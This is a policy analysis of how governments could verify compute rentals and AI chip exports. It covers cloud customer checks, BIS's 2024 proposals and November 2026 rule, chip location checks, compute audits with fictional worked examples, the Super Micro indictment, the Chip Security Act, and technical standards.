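The history of banking suggests two problems with disclosure rules. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their deposits, a practice called structuring. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply. Computing providers would probably behave similarly if nobody enforced the rules.

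Providers would have to compare their customer lists to catch customers who split orders between them. These lists are trade secrets, and US competition law may also restrict rivals from sharing them. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. But a company that splits an order will probably use subsidiaries with different names, which the method would miss unless both providers recorded the ultimate parent company under the same identification number.

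Egan and Heim expected the compliance burden to be low because only a few large companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could serve a customer above their threshold. The November 2026 rule also covers smaller operators, since 42 servers of B200 chips reach 12 million TPP. An operator of that size may have no compliance department. Small operators could share the cost by hiring the same checking service, because a check of a tenant's owners would give the same result for any operator.

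The checks also collect personal data. European privacy law protects individuals much more than companies, so chip counts raise few difficulties, but Egan and Heim's list includes owners' home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers. European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the customer's own government when it is an American ally, and the two governments could agree on what to exchange. This would probably be slower, but it seems more likely to survive a court challenge.

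### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and other public information, and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
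| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Activity of the cluster | Electricity use, data traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do; others could collect it | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| The work itself | Programs, training data, model settings | No, not without inspecting the customer's work | It is already hidden |

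It is much easier to establish how much computing a customer used than who the customer is or what the computing was for. Billing records give only the maximum amount of computing a customer could have done, while measurements inside the machines give a better estimate of the actual amount.

Patterns of activity can also suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. During a large training run, thousands of chips typically run at a steady rate and exchange data with one another in regular patterns, while little data enters or leaves the cluster. A service that answers users' questions has to exchange data with those users. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software used measurements from individual machines to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

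The researchers got this result mostly on jobs they ran themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial provider would find. Even the same error rate would produce mostly false alarms. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them reportable training runs, and its software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would raise about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Heim and colleagues recommend asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the measurements, and investigating when the two disagree.

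Such a comparison would help only partly with BIS's exemption for recommender systems. A recommender choosing videos for users exchanges data with them all day, so an operator can tell it apart from a large training run. But training a recommender is much harder to tell apart from training a language model, so there the operator would have to trust the customer or see evidence from inside the job.

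Closer measurement reduces customers' privacy even when nobody reads their files, because patterns in the machines' activity can reveal something about the data. Providers would at least have to state in their contracts what they measure, how long they keep the measurements and who may see them. Heim and colleagues hope that *confidential computing* will eventually reduce this conflict between measurement and privacy. Recent chips can run a program in a sealed area that the provider cannot look into, and can issue a signed statement about what ran there. A customer might use this to prove, without showing the provider its data, that it did not train on a certain dataset. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested the method for this purpose in commercial use.

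### Two American proposals from 2024

In January 2024, the US government tried to turn parts of this into law with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined orders from two presidents. President Trump's January 2021 order responded to foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a concern about foreigners who rent computing power to train AI models.

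Under the proposal, American IaaS providers would have had to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened or kept an account of any size, and ensure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when they knew that a foreign customer's rental could be used to train a large AI model that might help with cyber-attacks. The report would have had to include at least the customer's name and the existence of the training run.

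The second trigger was vague. Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that it could cover every sufficiently large model, because the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical parameters. The Secretary could also have restricted accounts for customers from a particular country or for a foreign person linked to repeated attacks. Providers with good security programmes could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. According to Mondaq, providers and resellers would have had a year after the final rule to set up the checks.

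The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 21 comments on an advance notice in 2021, before AI training was part of the plan. Providers normally asked new customers for little more than an e-mail address and a means of payment, and most commenters expected substantial costs. Some argued that skilled hackers would get around the checks. Others predicted that foreign customers would leave for non-American suppliers if the government could restrict their accounts. A few instead opposed exemptions, saying they would defeat the purpose.

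The objection about evasion is strong for hackers, who may need a few servers for a week and can use a stolen identity, but much weaker for a company that wants a thousand connected GPUs for months. Applying the same checks to both groups puts the largest burden where the checks achieve least. Egan and Heim had suggested a better division, with light checks for all infrastructure customers and thorough ones for those above a high threshold.

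Whether customers would move abroad depends on what the rule covers. Under the January proposal, a customer could have avoided the checks by leaving American companies and their resellers for a Malaysian operator. Coverage under the November 2026 rule depends on the chips instead, so moving to that operator does not help a Chinese customer if the operator uses controlled American chips. Moving to a data centre with Huawei chips might help, but the customer would have to accept less powerful hardware and adapt its software.

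The second proposal came in September 2024 and dealt with developers and owners of large clusters in the United States. It appeared as the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Its triggers came from Executive Order 14110 and included 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Reporting would have worked as follows:

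1. Every quarter, a company above a threshold tells BIS what it did in that quarter and what it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. A company that falls below the thresholds keeps filing until it has confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing has changed.

The duty to report plans mattered because a run of 10^26 operations can take only about a month, so a report on past activity alone could arrive after the model was finished.

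The proposal combined all three kinds of information. Cluster owners would have reported location and total computing power. Developers would have reported who held a model's parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. BIS named four dangers that such tests might cover: a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, and copy itself.

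In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but that matters less for a reporting rule than for an export restriction. A more serious weakness was that BIS had no way to check what companies reported. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on defence supplies that lets the government demand information from industry. Heim and colleagues had noted that this power does not amount to a permanent system of reporting and verification.

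Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the January proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which used a copy from March 2025. Its entry on the September proposal, based on a copy from November 2024, described that proposal as not finalised. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction both proposals relied on for collecting reports on AI training. The identity checks had a separate basis in Trump's 2021 order, which a later administration could use if it wanted to revive them.

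### What a risk disclosure should contain

Executive Order 14110 asked developers for test results and protective measures, but it left incidents and gaps in testing to a general item on other safety information. A fuller disclosure would have five parts:

- **Foreseeable harmful uses.** The discloser names the harm, who might cause it, and roughly how much skill and computing they would need. "The service could be misused" tells an official nothing.
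- **Safeguards.** It describes each measure and states whether anyone has tested it.
- **Residual risk.** It explains what could still go wrong with the safeguards working as intended.
- **Incidents.** It reports what happened, when it found out and what it did, including near misses.
- **What it does not know.** It lists what it has not tested and what it cannot see.

A developer can describe a model's abilities, but a provider that rents out hardware can mostly describe its own service and customers. The sample risk disclosure below is for a provider. Customers' names and chip counts would go in a separate report so that officials could share the disclosure more widely.

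**ILLUSTRATION ONLY. The company, the events and all the figures are fictional.**

| Kelapa Compute, Johor | Risk disclosure for January to March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Service covered | Rental of 6,000 H100s at two linked sites. Kelapa does not offer hosted models. |
| Foreseeable harmful uses | A customer with about 250 chips could adapt an existing model to find software flaws, then download it. A tenant could let a military user work through its account. |
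| Safeguards | Kelapa checked the owners of all 11 customers with 250 chips or more. Contracts forbid resale without consent. In a February test, staff cut off a cluster in 40 minutes. |
| Residual risk | Customers below 250 chips pass only a payment and e-mail check. Any customer could finish a small harmful project before the quarterly review. Kelapa considers the second risk more serious. |
| Incidents | On 9 February, Kelapa found that a tenant had let an undeclared company use 200 chips for six days. It suspended the account that day and told the agency on 11 February. |
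| What Kelapa does not know | What the undeclared company ran. Whether any customer also rents elsewhere. Who benefits from a trust that owns 30% of one customer. Whether two customers' declared recommender systems are the only programs on their chips. |
| Changes since the last report | From April, the owner checks will start at 100 chips. |
| Responsible officer | Head of compliance. Next report due 15 July 2027. |

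The entry on what Kelapa does not know would probably help officials most, because they can use it to decide what to ask next. It is also the entry a company's lawyers would most want to delete, because a written doubt about a customer could later count as evidence that the provider had "knowledge" under the EAR. To get honest answers, a rule should protect companies that promptly report a doubt and act on it, and penalize only those that hide one.

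Small providers could reasonably file a shorter form. An operator with 50 GPUs and no customer near the threshold has little to say about foreseeable harm, and a long form would encourage it to copy a consultant's standard phrases.

### Confidential reports or publication

In its September 2024 proposal, BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat all of it as confidential. Confidentiality is justified because a rival could use the number of chips a laboratory has reserved to infer its plans, and a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Companies will also admit more when only officials can read what they submit.

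But confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the agency uses the information or whether its threshold makes sense. Foreign customers, such as those in Europe, may also distrust secret reports because they don't know where their ownership records and chip counts would end up. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to obtain data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

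Publishing totals is a partial answer. Heim and colleagues suggest aggregated, anonymous statistics on the use of computing power. An agency could publish these with the number of customers above the threshold and the number that providers refused. Totals can still identify a company when there are few large customers. A figure for DayOne alone would largely describe its one dominant customer. The agency would have to combine figures from several operators, or publish them by region and after a delay.

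Information about risk should be divided differently between the public and the government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to serious risks and a report on each new leading model, while reports of critical safety incidents go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests. This arrangement makes sense for cloud providers too. Kelapa could publish its safeguards and disclose that a tenant had broken the resale rule, but give the tenant's name only to the agency. It should also keep confidential the 250-chip threshold for its owner checks, since a customer who knew it could order 249 chips to avoid them.

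## Checking that the disclosures are true

To avoid losing a large tenant, a cloud provider might understate how many chips the tenant uses, and a tenant that expects to be refused might hide who owns it. Officials therefore need evidence other than the statements of these two parties. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten ways to get such evidence that could be working in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald finished the paper before the November rule, when limits on cloud customers were still hypothetical, but several of their methods suit the rule.

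### Where the chips are, who uses them and what for

Avellar and Grunewald sort the methods by what each one verifies. End-location checks establish whether chips are still where the exporter was allowed to send them. End-user checks establish whether buyers and tenants are who they claim to be. End-use checks look for prohibited uses and can also measure how much computing a customer received.

| Question | Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
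|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Where? | On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Where? | Remote video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Where? | Video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Where? | Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
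| Where? | Location from signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Who? | Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Who? | Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| What for? | Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| What for? | Audits of computing supplied | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

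A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, front companies and professional smugglers would all find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated actor could evade it, and "low" means that a moderately resourced actor could. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. Their rating for signal delay looks generous, because they also describe weaknesses that a capable adversary could exploit.

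All three methods rated high check where chips are. Under a random return request, for example, BIS would name a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have a day or two to deliver it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Delivery would be good evidence that the chip had not gone to China. But in an ordinary breach of the November rule, the chips never leave Malaysia, and a customer in Shanghai uses them over a network. Officials have to rely on lower-rated methods to detect that.

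### Auditing the customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald designed this audit for companies that export chips. It has three steps:

1. For each customer above a set size, the exporter submits a standard report by an accredited auditor or screening company. The report covers the customer's owners, sites and intended use, the results of searches in sanctions lists, any warning signs and how the exporter resolved them.
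2. A BIS computer system compares the reports with export licences and shipping records. It flags any large customer without a report and any report that names the wrong facility.
3. BIS officers read the high-risk reports and decide whether to investigate.

The second step would need to change for a cloud provider. Shipping records show which chips the provider bought but not who rents them, so BIS would have no customer list of its own to compare with the reports. The auditor would need the provider's complete billing list, including customers the provider considers too small to report. It could then pick customers at random and repeat the ownership check using company registers.

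This kind of audit can show that a provider asked the right questions. It can also uncover "self-blinding", in which a company deliberately avoids learning something, such as by telling sales staff not to discuss what a customer will do with its chips. But the audit cannot establish that the customer's answers were true. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are statements companies make about themselves, and a company planning to evade the rules will not admit it. If the company register is wrong about who owns the customer, the provider's file will still look complete.

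### Auditing the computing supplied

The provider starts with its allocation logs, which show which machines were assigned to each account and when. It calculates each customer's total FLOP from these logs, billing records and any measurements of the chips' activity, then checks the result against the hours it billed. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. That is too slow for the November threshold, because a customer could rent 2,000 chips for three months and leave before the report was due.

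Suppose an auditor examines Kelapa Compute, the fictional operator in the sample risk disclosure, for April to June 2027 (91 days, or 2,184 hours). Kelapa has declared one customer that counts towards BIS's threshold, the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company.

| Record | Entry for the quarter | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customer declaration | 600 H100s throughout | 1,310,400 |
| Billing record | 600 H100s throughout | 1,310,400 |
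| Allocation log | 600 H100s throughout, and 200 more in the same cluster from 1 May to 19 June | 1,550,400 |

The declaration and the bill match, but the log contains 240,000 extra chip-hours, equal to 200 chips running for 50 days. Those chips brought the subsidiary's cluster to 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million. The auditor would miss this if they used the quarterly average, only 710 chips, or 11.2 million TPP. Checking a limit on capacity therefore requires the dates in the log, although billing totals are enough to check a limit on cumulative computing.

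The auditor then searches Kelapa's accounts for whoever paid for the 200 chips, and finds a trading company in Dubai that declared no Chinese owner. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the log might list machines in the wrong cluster because technicians moved them during repairs. In that case Kelapa corrects the log and shows the auditor the repair records. But if the subsidiary did use the chips, Kelapa would have needed a licence before 1 May even though the Dubai company paid, because the rule also covers indirect access. If the Dubai company has the same Shenzhen parent, Kelapa's ownership check failed too.

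Kelapa should cut off the extra chips while it investigates, because it can no longer say it had no reason to suspect a breach. The auditor reports the mismatch to BIS, which has to find out what Kelapa knew in May. By then the subsidiary has had 50 days to finish its work and download the results, so the audit mainly helps punish this breach and discourage others.

The auditor can also check that no chips are missing from the log. Kelapa owns 6,000 H100s, so the quarter contains 13,104,000 chip-hours, and each should appear as rented, idle or under repair. A large gap would mean either careless records or customers that Kelapa left out.

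Even a perfect match would not show what the subsidiary ran on the chips, or whether it rented more chips from another provider. To address the second problem, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Locating the chips

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge that it can answer only with this key, and measures how long the answer takes.

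No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer gives officials a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that the chip has moved, because a busy network also causes delays.

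Chipmakers would write the software and run the landmarks, and BIS would ask exporters or chip owners to start the checks. The records needed are the response times and, ideally, a register of where each chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first.

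The method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect a diversion while the chip is in transit or in a warehouse. A capable adversary might also be able to distort the timing or take over a landmark. A dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries would make this harder.

For cloud services, the larger limitation is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Kelapa's chips could all pass the check every day while tenants in Shanghai used all of them. The check would still confirm that the chips in Kelapa's log are in Johor. It would also help if the rental rule works and so makes smuggling more attractive.

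### The Super Micro indictment

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that non-working replicas stood in for servers already sent to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

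If the allegations are true, the equipment, the labels and one of the people present were all part of the deception, so an inspector could have found the expected machines with plausible labels and still reached the wrong conclusion. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance, confirm that the equipment works, and look for signs of tampering. Their strongest suggestion is to have a running chip prove its identity with its secret key.

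Inspectors can also use records kept by companies with no stake in the result, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings. By the earlier estimate of about one megawatt for 758 H100s, 2,000 working H100s would use roughly 2.6 megawatts, while replicas would use almost no power.

Inspections cover only the sites that inspectors know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on routine inspections of nuclear facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. A cloud provider could likewise report one data centre accurately and omit another, which officials might discover only from the chip seller's delivery records.

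### The inspectors BIS has

BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. That region includes four of the five countries where the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips. A Senate report counted 11 such officers worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. A Commerce spokesperson replied that the agency's budget had been stagnant for a decade. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

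Money is only part of the problem with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) export checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports for a check after delivery, or one in 14,600. That rate is not alarming in itself, because most exports are ordinary goods. But 99 of the 642 checks were still open, and nobody had carried out 23 of those 99. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with an unsatisfactory result, BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list. BIS's software cannot alert officials to an overdue check, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

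BIS rates each check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. Officers use "unverified" when they cannot complete a check, for example because the company refuses access. Cloud audits should have the same category, so that a provider with missing logs does not get the same result as one whose logs match its bills.

The United States had similar trouble with its supercomputer controls in the 1990s. The defence act for fiscal year 1998 required officials to check computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to tier 3 countries, which included China and Russia. Ordinary desktop computers reached that speed within a few years. In 1999 Congress allowed the threshold for these checks to rise with the threshold for advance notice of exports, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report that about 700 inspections had still not been done in January 2002, including some of computers that were no longer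 advanced enough to control.

China refused such visits until 1998, when it signed an agreement with the United States. A Commerce official testified that even after the agreement, Chinese authorities denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses. The inspectors therefore had a long list of machines that hardly mattered, without access to some of the important ones.

A similar backlog could build up under the November rule if BIS tries to check every licensed data centre equally often. BIS would do better to focus on providers close to the threshold and on those whose records do not match. It should also make access for inspectors a condition of the licence.

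### Private auditors

Grunewald proposes that BIS let private firms do most of the inspecting. Importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalise the auditor for failing to carry it out. The basic method would be random visits to data centres, where auditors would count the servers and examine a few closely.

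Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme.

The estimate comes to about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit by someone able to test servers, although Grunewald considers it an upper bound. Even at ten times that price, the audits would cost only 0.05% as much as the chips. The detection rate is more doubtful, since the Super Micro case suggests that an inspector can visit the right building and still miss the problem. If each visit were half as likely to reveal a diversion as the estimate assumes, the chance of detection within six months would fall from 95% to about 78%.

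The proposal also creates a conflict of interest, because the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports a diversion may lose that client, and other importers may prefer a firm that finds fewer problems. The January 2026 chip rule bars testing laboratories from having any financial interest in a sale apart from their fee, but a similar rule for auditors would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the fee. BIS could penalise auditors that skip inspections, but that would not stop an auditor from making every visit without checking carefully.

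BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund that importers pay into, and repeating some inspections with its own staff. Random assignment would weaken the price competition that Grunewald counts on to make audits cheaper, but that is a small loss at 0.005% of the purchase price.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Companies would also have to tell BIS when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

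Commerce could choose the mechanism. Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as options. These differ greatly in value, since a legal attestation is just another statement by the company. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, when inspectors need to come at random or at short notice. "Periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them when it writes the rule.

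The industry has given different accounts of whether location tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account fits with Nvidia's work on its own location software, though an optional tool is easier to provide than one that must work against an owner who wants to hide a chip.

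The annual defence bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the negotiated text, released on 8 December, includes chip-tracking requirements and that the House could vote on it that week. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told them that the bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would settle much of the doubt about BIS's power over rentals. But BIS would need providers' logs and ownership records to enforce the requirement, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of ten extra staff covers only the Chip Security Act.

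## Who writes the technical standards

Two auditors who examine the same operator's logs will reach the same total only if they count in the same way. They need technical standards for this, which are written agreements on how to define, measure, build or run something. Most standards come from a community of practice, meaning the engineers, operators, auditors and officials who do the same technical work and agree on how to do it. Companies can generally ignore a standard until a law, licence or contract refers to it.

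### What a threshold depends on

NIST and the international standards bodies have defined cloud computing and its layers, but what counts as "one cluster" is still unsettled. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS defines linked data centres by what the network does, such as balancing workloads, and not by its speed. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, specified a speed of 100 gigabits per second for connections inside one data centre.

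Engineers could work out what connection speed between sites matters for training. DeepSeek's published figures imply that its V3 model completed a training step about every 20 seconds. In ordinary training, the sites would have to exchange their adjustments to the model after each step. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so at two bytes each, the exchange would take about 107 seconds over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link. Two sites connected only by that link would train the model very slowly, although they could easily run copies of the finished model side by side. Some newer training methods exchange adjustments much less often, so any definition based on link speed would need regular revision.

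The TPP formula settles most questions about measuring chips, including how to treat precision and the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros (sparsity). But new number formats keep appearing. In 2023 AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies published a family of them through the Open Compute Project, which shares designs for data centre hardware. In the smallest format, each number has 4 bits and every group of 32 numbers shares another 8 bits that set their scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per number. The most natural reading of the export rule counts only the 4 bits. Counting 4.25 would raise a chip's TPP at that precision by 6%. For comparison, Nvidia designed the H20 to be only 1% below a threshold.

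Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a customer achieves, matters for a limit on training compute but not for a limit on capacity. A customer who runs 3,000 H100s for 100 days uses about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so a run that a developer reports at 8 × 10^24 may have crossed the threshold.

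Several chipmakers already share a design for the part of a chip that stores its identity, and general formats exist for a machine to prove which software it started with. Cloud providers also have well-tested ways to keep one customer's programs separate from another's. But there is no agreement yet on what a chip should report for an export check, who should receive the report, or what format would work for every manufacturer. Location checks would also need such an agreement.

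Data centres have detailed standards for physical and network security, but standards for checking customers are less developed. Banks follow recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, while cloud providers have no equivalent. Cloud providers also lack a common form for reporting that a customer broke an export condition, although they have many procedures for reporting break-ins.

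The groups below have all produced something that a threshold could use.

| Group | Relevant work | Main limit for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's technical advisory committees | Advice that simplified the chip calculation in 2023 | Many members work for companies that the rules affect |
| Wassenaar Arrangement's Experts Group | Negotiates the computer entries that use adjusted peak performance | Needs consensus among 42 states, Russia included; China is not a member |
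| NIST | The cloud definition, security controls, and a 2015 trial that restricted jobs to servers in a chosen location | The trial relied on a location tag, so it trusted whoever installed the tag |
| ISO/IEC committees on cloud computing and AI | Shared vocabularies, and a management standard for organisations that build or use AI | Their main standards do not cover adding up a customer's capacity |
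| Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | A catalogue of 197 security controls and a public register of providers' assessments | Covers the provider's security, not who owns its customers |
| Open Compute Project | Number formats, and Caliptra, a shared design for chip identity | Large hardware makers and buyers do most of the work |
| MLCommons, an industry group | MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast systems train or run given models | Companies tune their entries, so ordinary customers will be slower |
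| Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers | A 2024 brief on measuring training compute | Cloud operators outside the largest companies have no seat |

### How an encryption standard entered export law

A file that an engineer in Texas sends to a colleague in Ohio can pass through a server in another country, which could count as an export if the file contains controlled technology. BIS's 2016 amendment exempts unclassified technology that is encrypted end to end and not deliberately stored in a D:5 country or Russia, provided no third party, such as the cloud provider, has the means to decrypt it. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, the encryption must also comply with the US government standard FIPS 140-2 "or its successors" and follow NIST guidance, or be at least as effective.

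NIST published FIPS 140-2 in 2001 to tell federal agencies which encryption products they could use. Accredited laboratories tested products against it, and manufacturers wanted government customers, so many commercial products already complied by 2016. BIS made the standard part of a legal test for private exporters simply by naming it.

The words "or its successors" also let the test change without a new export rule. FIPS 140-3, which NIST approved in 2019, is based largely on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. China has a vote in the committee responsible for that standard. A condition in American export law therefore rests partly on a text that Chinese engineers helped to review. This has caused little trouble, presumably because both countries want encryption that works.

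The provision for equally effective encryption keeps the law from forcing everyone to use one standard, but an exporter that relies on it must be able to show that its method is as effective as the standard.

The arrangement works because the standard and the exemption both address whether an outsider can read the data. BIS made the political choice separately, by listing the countries where nobody may store the data. The exemption is also narrow. It covers sending and storing data, but a customer that wants a foreign server to process its data normally has to decrypt it there, and so probably loses the exemption.

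### Security rules for approved data centres

BIS relied on many more standards in its programme for "validated end users", buyers it approves in advance so that suppliers can ship to them without a separate licence each time. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres, which BIS expected to meet the highest security standards in return for "facilitated access" to chips.

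The AI Diffusion Rule then added detailed requirements in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. An approved data centre had to comply with NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, at the FedRAMP High level. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services it uses. Its High level is for the most sensitive unclassified data and has about 410 controls. BIS added nine more, including round-the-clock guards and attempts by testers to break into the building. A FedRAMP-recognised assessor had to certify compliance every year.

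Other requirements came from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to report any theft or loss of chips in transit within 30 days.

An engineering standard can turn a worry into a measurable limit, as one rule on model theft did. The operator had to set a maximum output rate for each route by which someone could reach a model's parameters. If someone could copy the whole model out by that route within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow interface, such as one that answers questions. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, less than a typical video call uses.

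The supplement also required the data centre to have a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so, and to have no ties to certain foreign militaries. The data centre had to remove from its supply chain advanced chips made by companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. A FedRAMP assessor is qualified to judge the guards and the network but has no special competence in human rights.

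The US government designed FedRAMP to protect the data that its agencies keep on a provider's machines, not to stop the provider from renting those machines to the wrong customer. An operator could satisfy every control and still rent 800 chips to a Shenzhen company through a front in Dubai. BIS therefore separately required applicants for approval in a single country to list their current and potential customers, and required cloud providers to explain how they managed their tenants' identities.

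The supplement also cited standards in two ways. It named NIST's catalogue without an edition, so the requirement could change whenever NIST revised the catalogue, but it fixed CISA's security goals at version 1.0. Operators know exactly what they must build when the edition is fixed, though it becomes outdated. An open reference keeps up with new threats, but it allows a standards agency to change an export condition without consulting exporters.

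BIS never tested most of this in practice. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 January 2026 as the start date for the baseline security duties, but BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that the November rule removed the data-centre framework from the regulations. It is less clear whether the simpler October 2024 version survives. The list could still serve as conditions on individual licences under the remote-access rule.

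### Rules that companies write for each other

A supplier can impose a standard much faster than a government can. Downing reported Nvidia's 51% non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners ten days before BIS's rule took effect. Nvidia did not need to consult anyone, and a partner that wants its next shipment has a strong reason to comply.

However, the quota is a poor model for a public standard. Outsiders know of it from press reports, which do not explain how a partner should classify a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, or how it could challenge Nvidia's decision. Nvidia also has its own reasons for favouring some partners over others. Measuring a share of revenue makes sense as a way to protect Nvidia's reputation and export licences, but it would be a strange way to limit dangerous capabilities.

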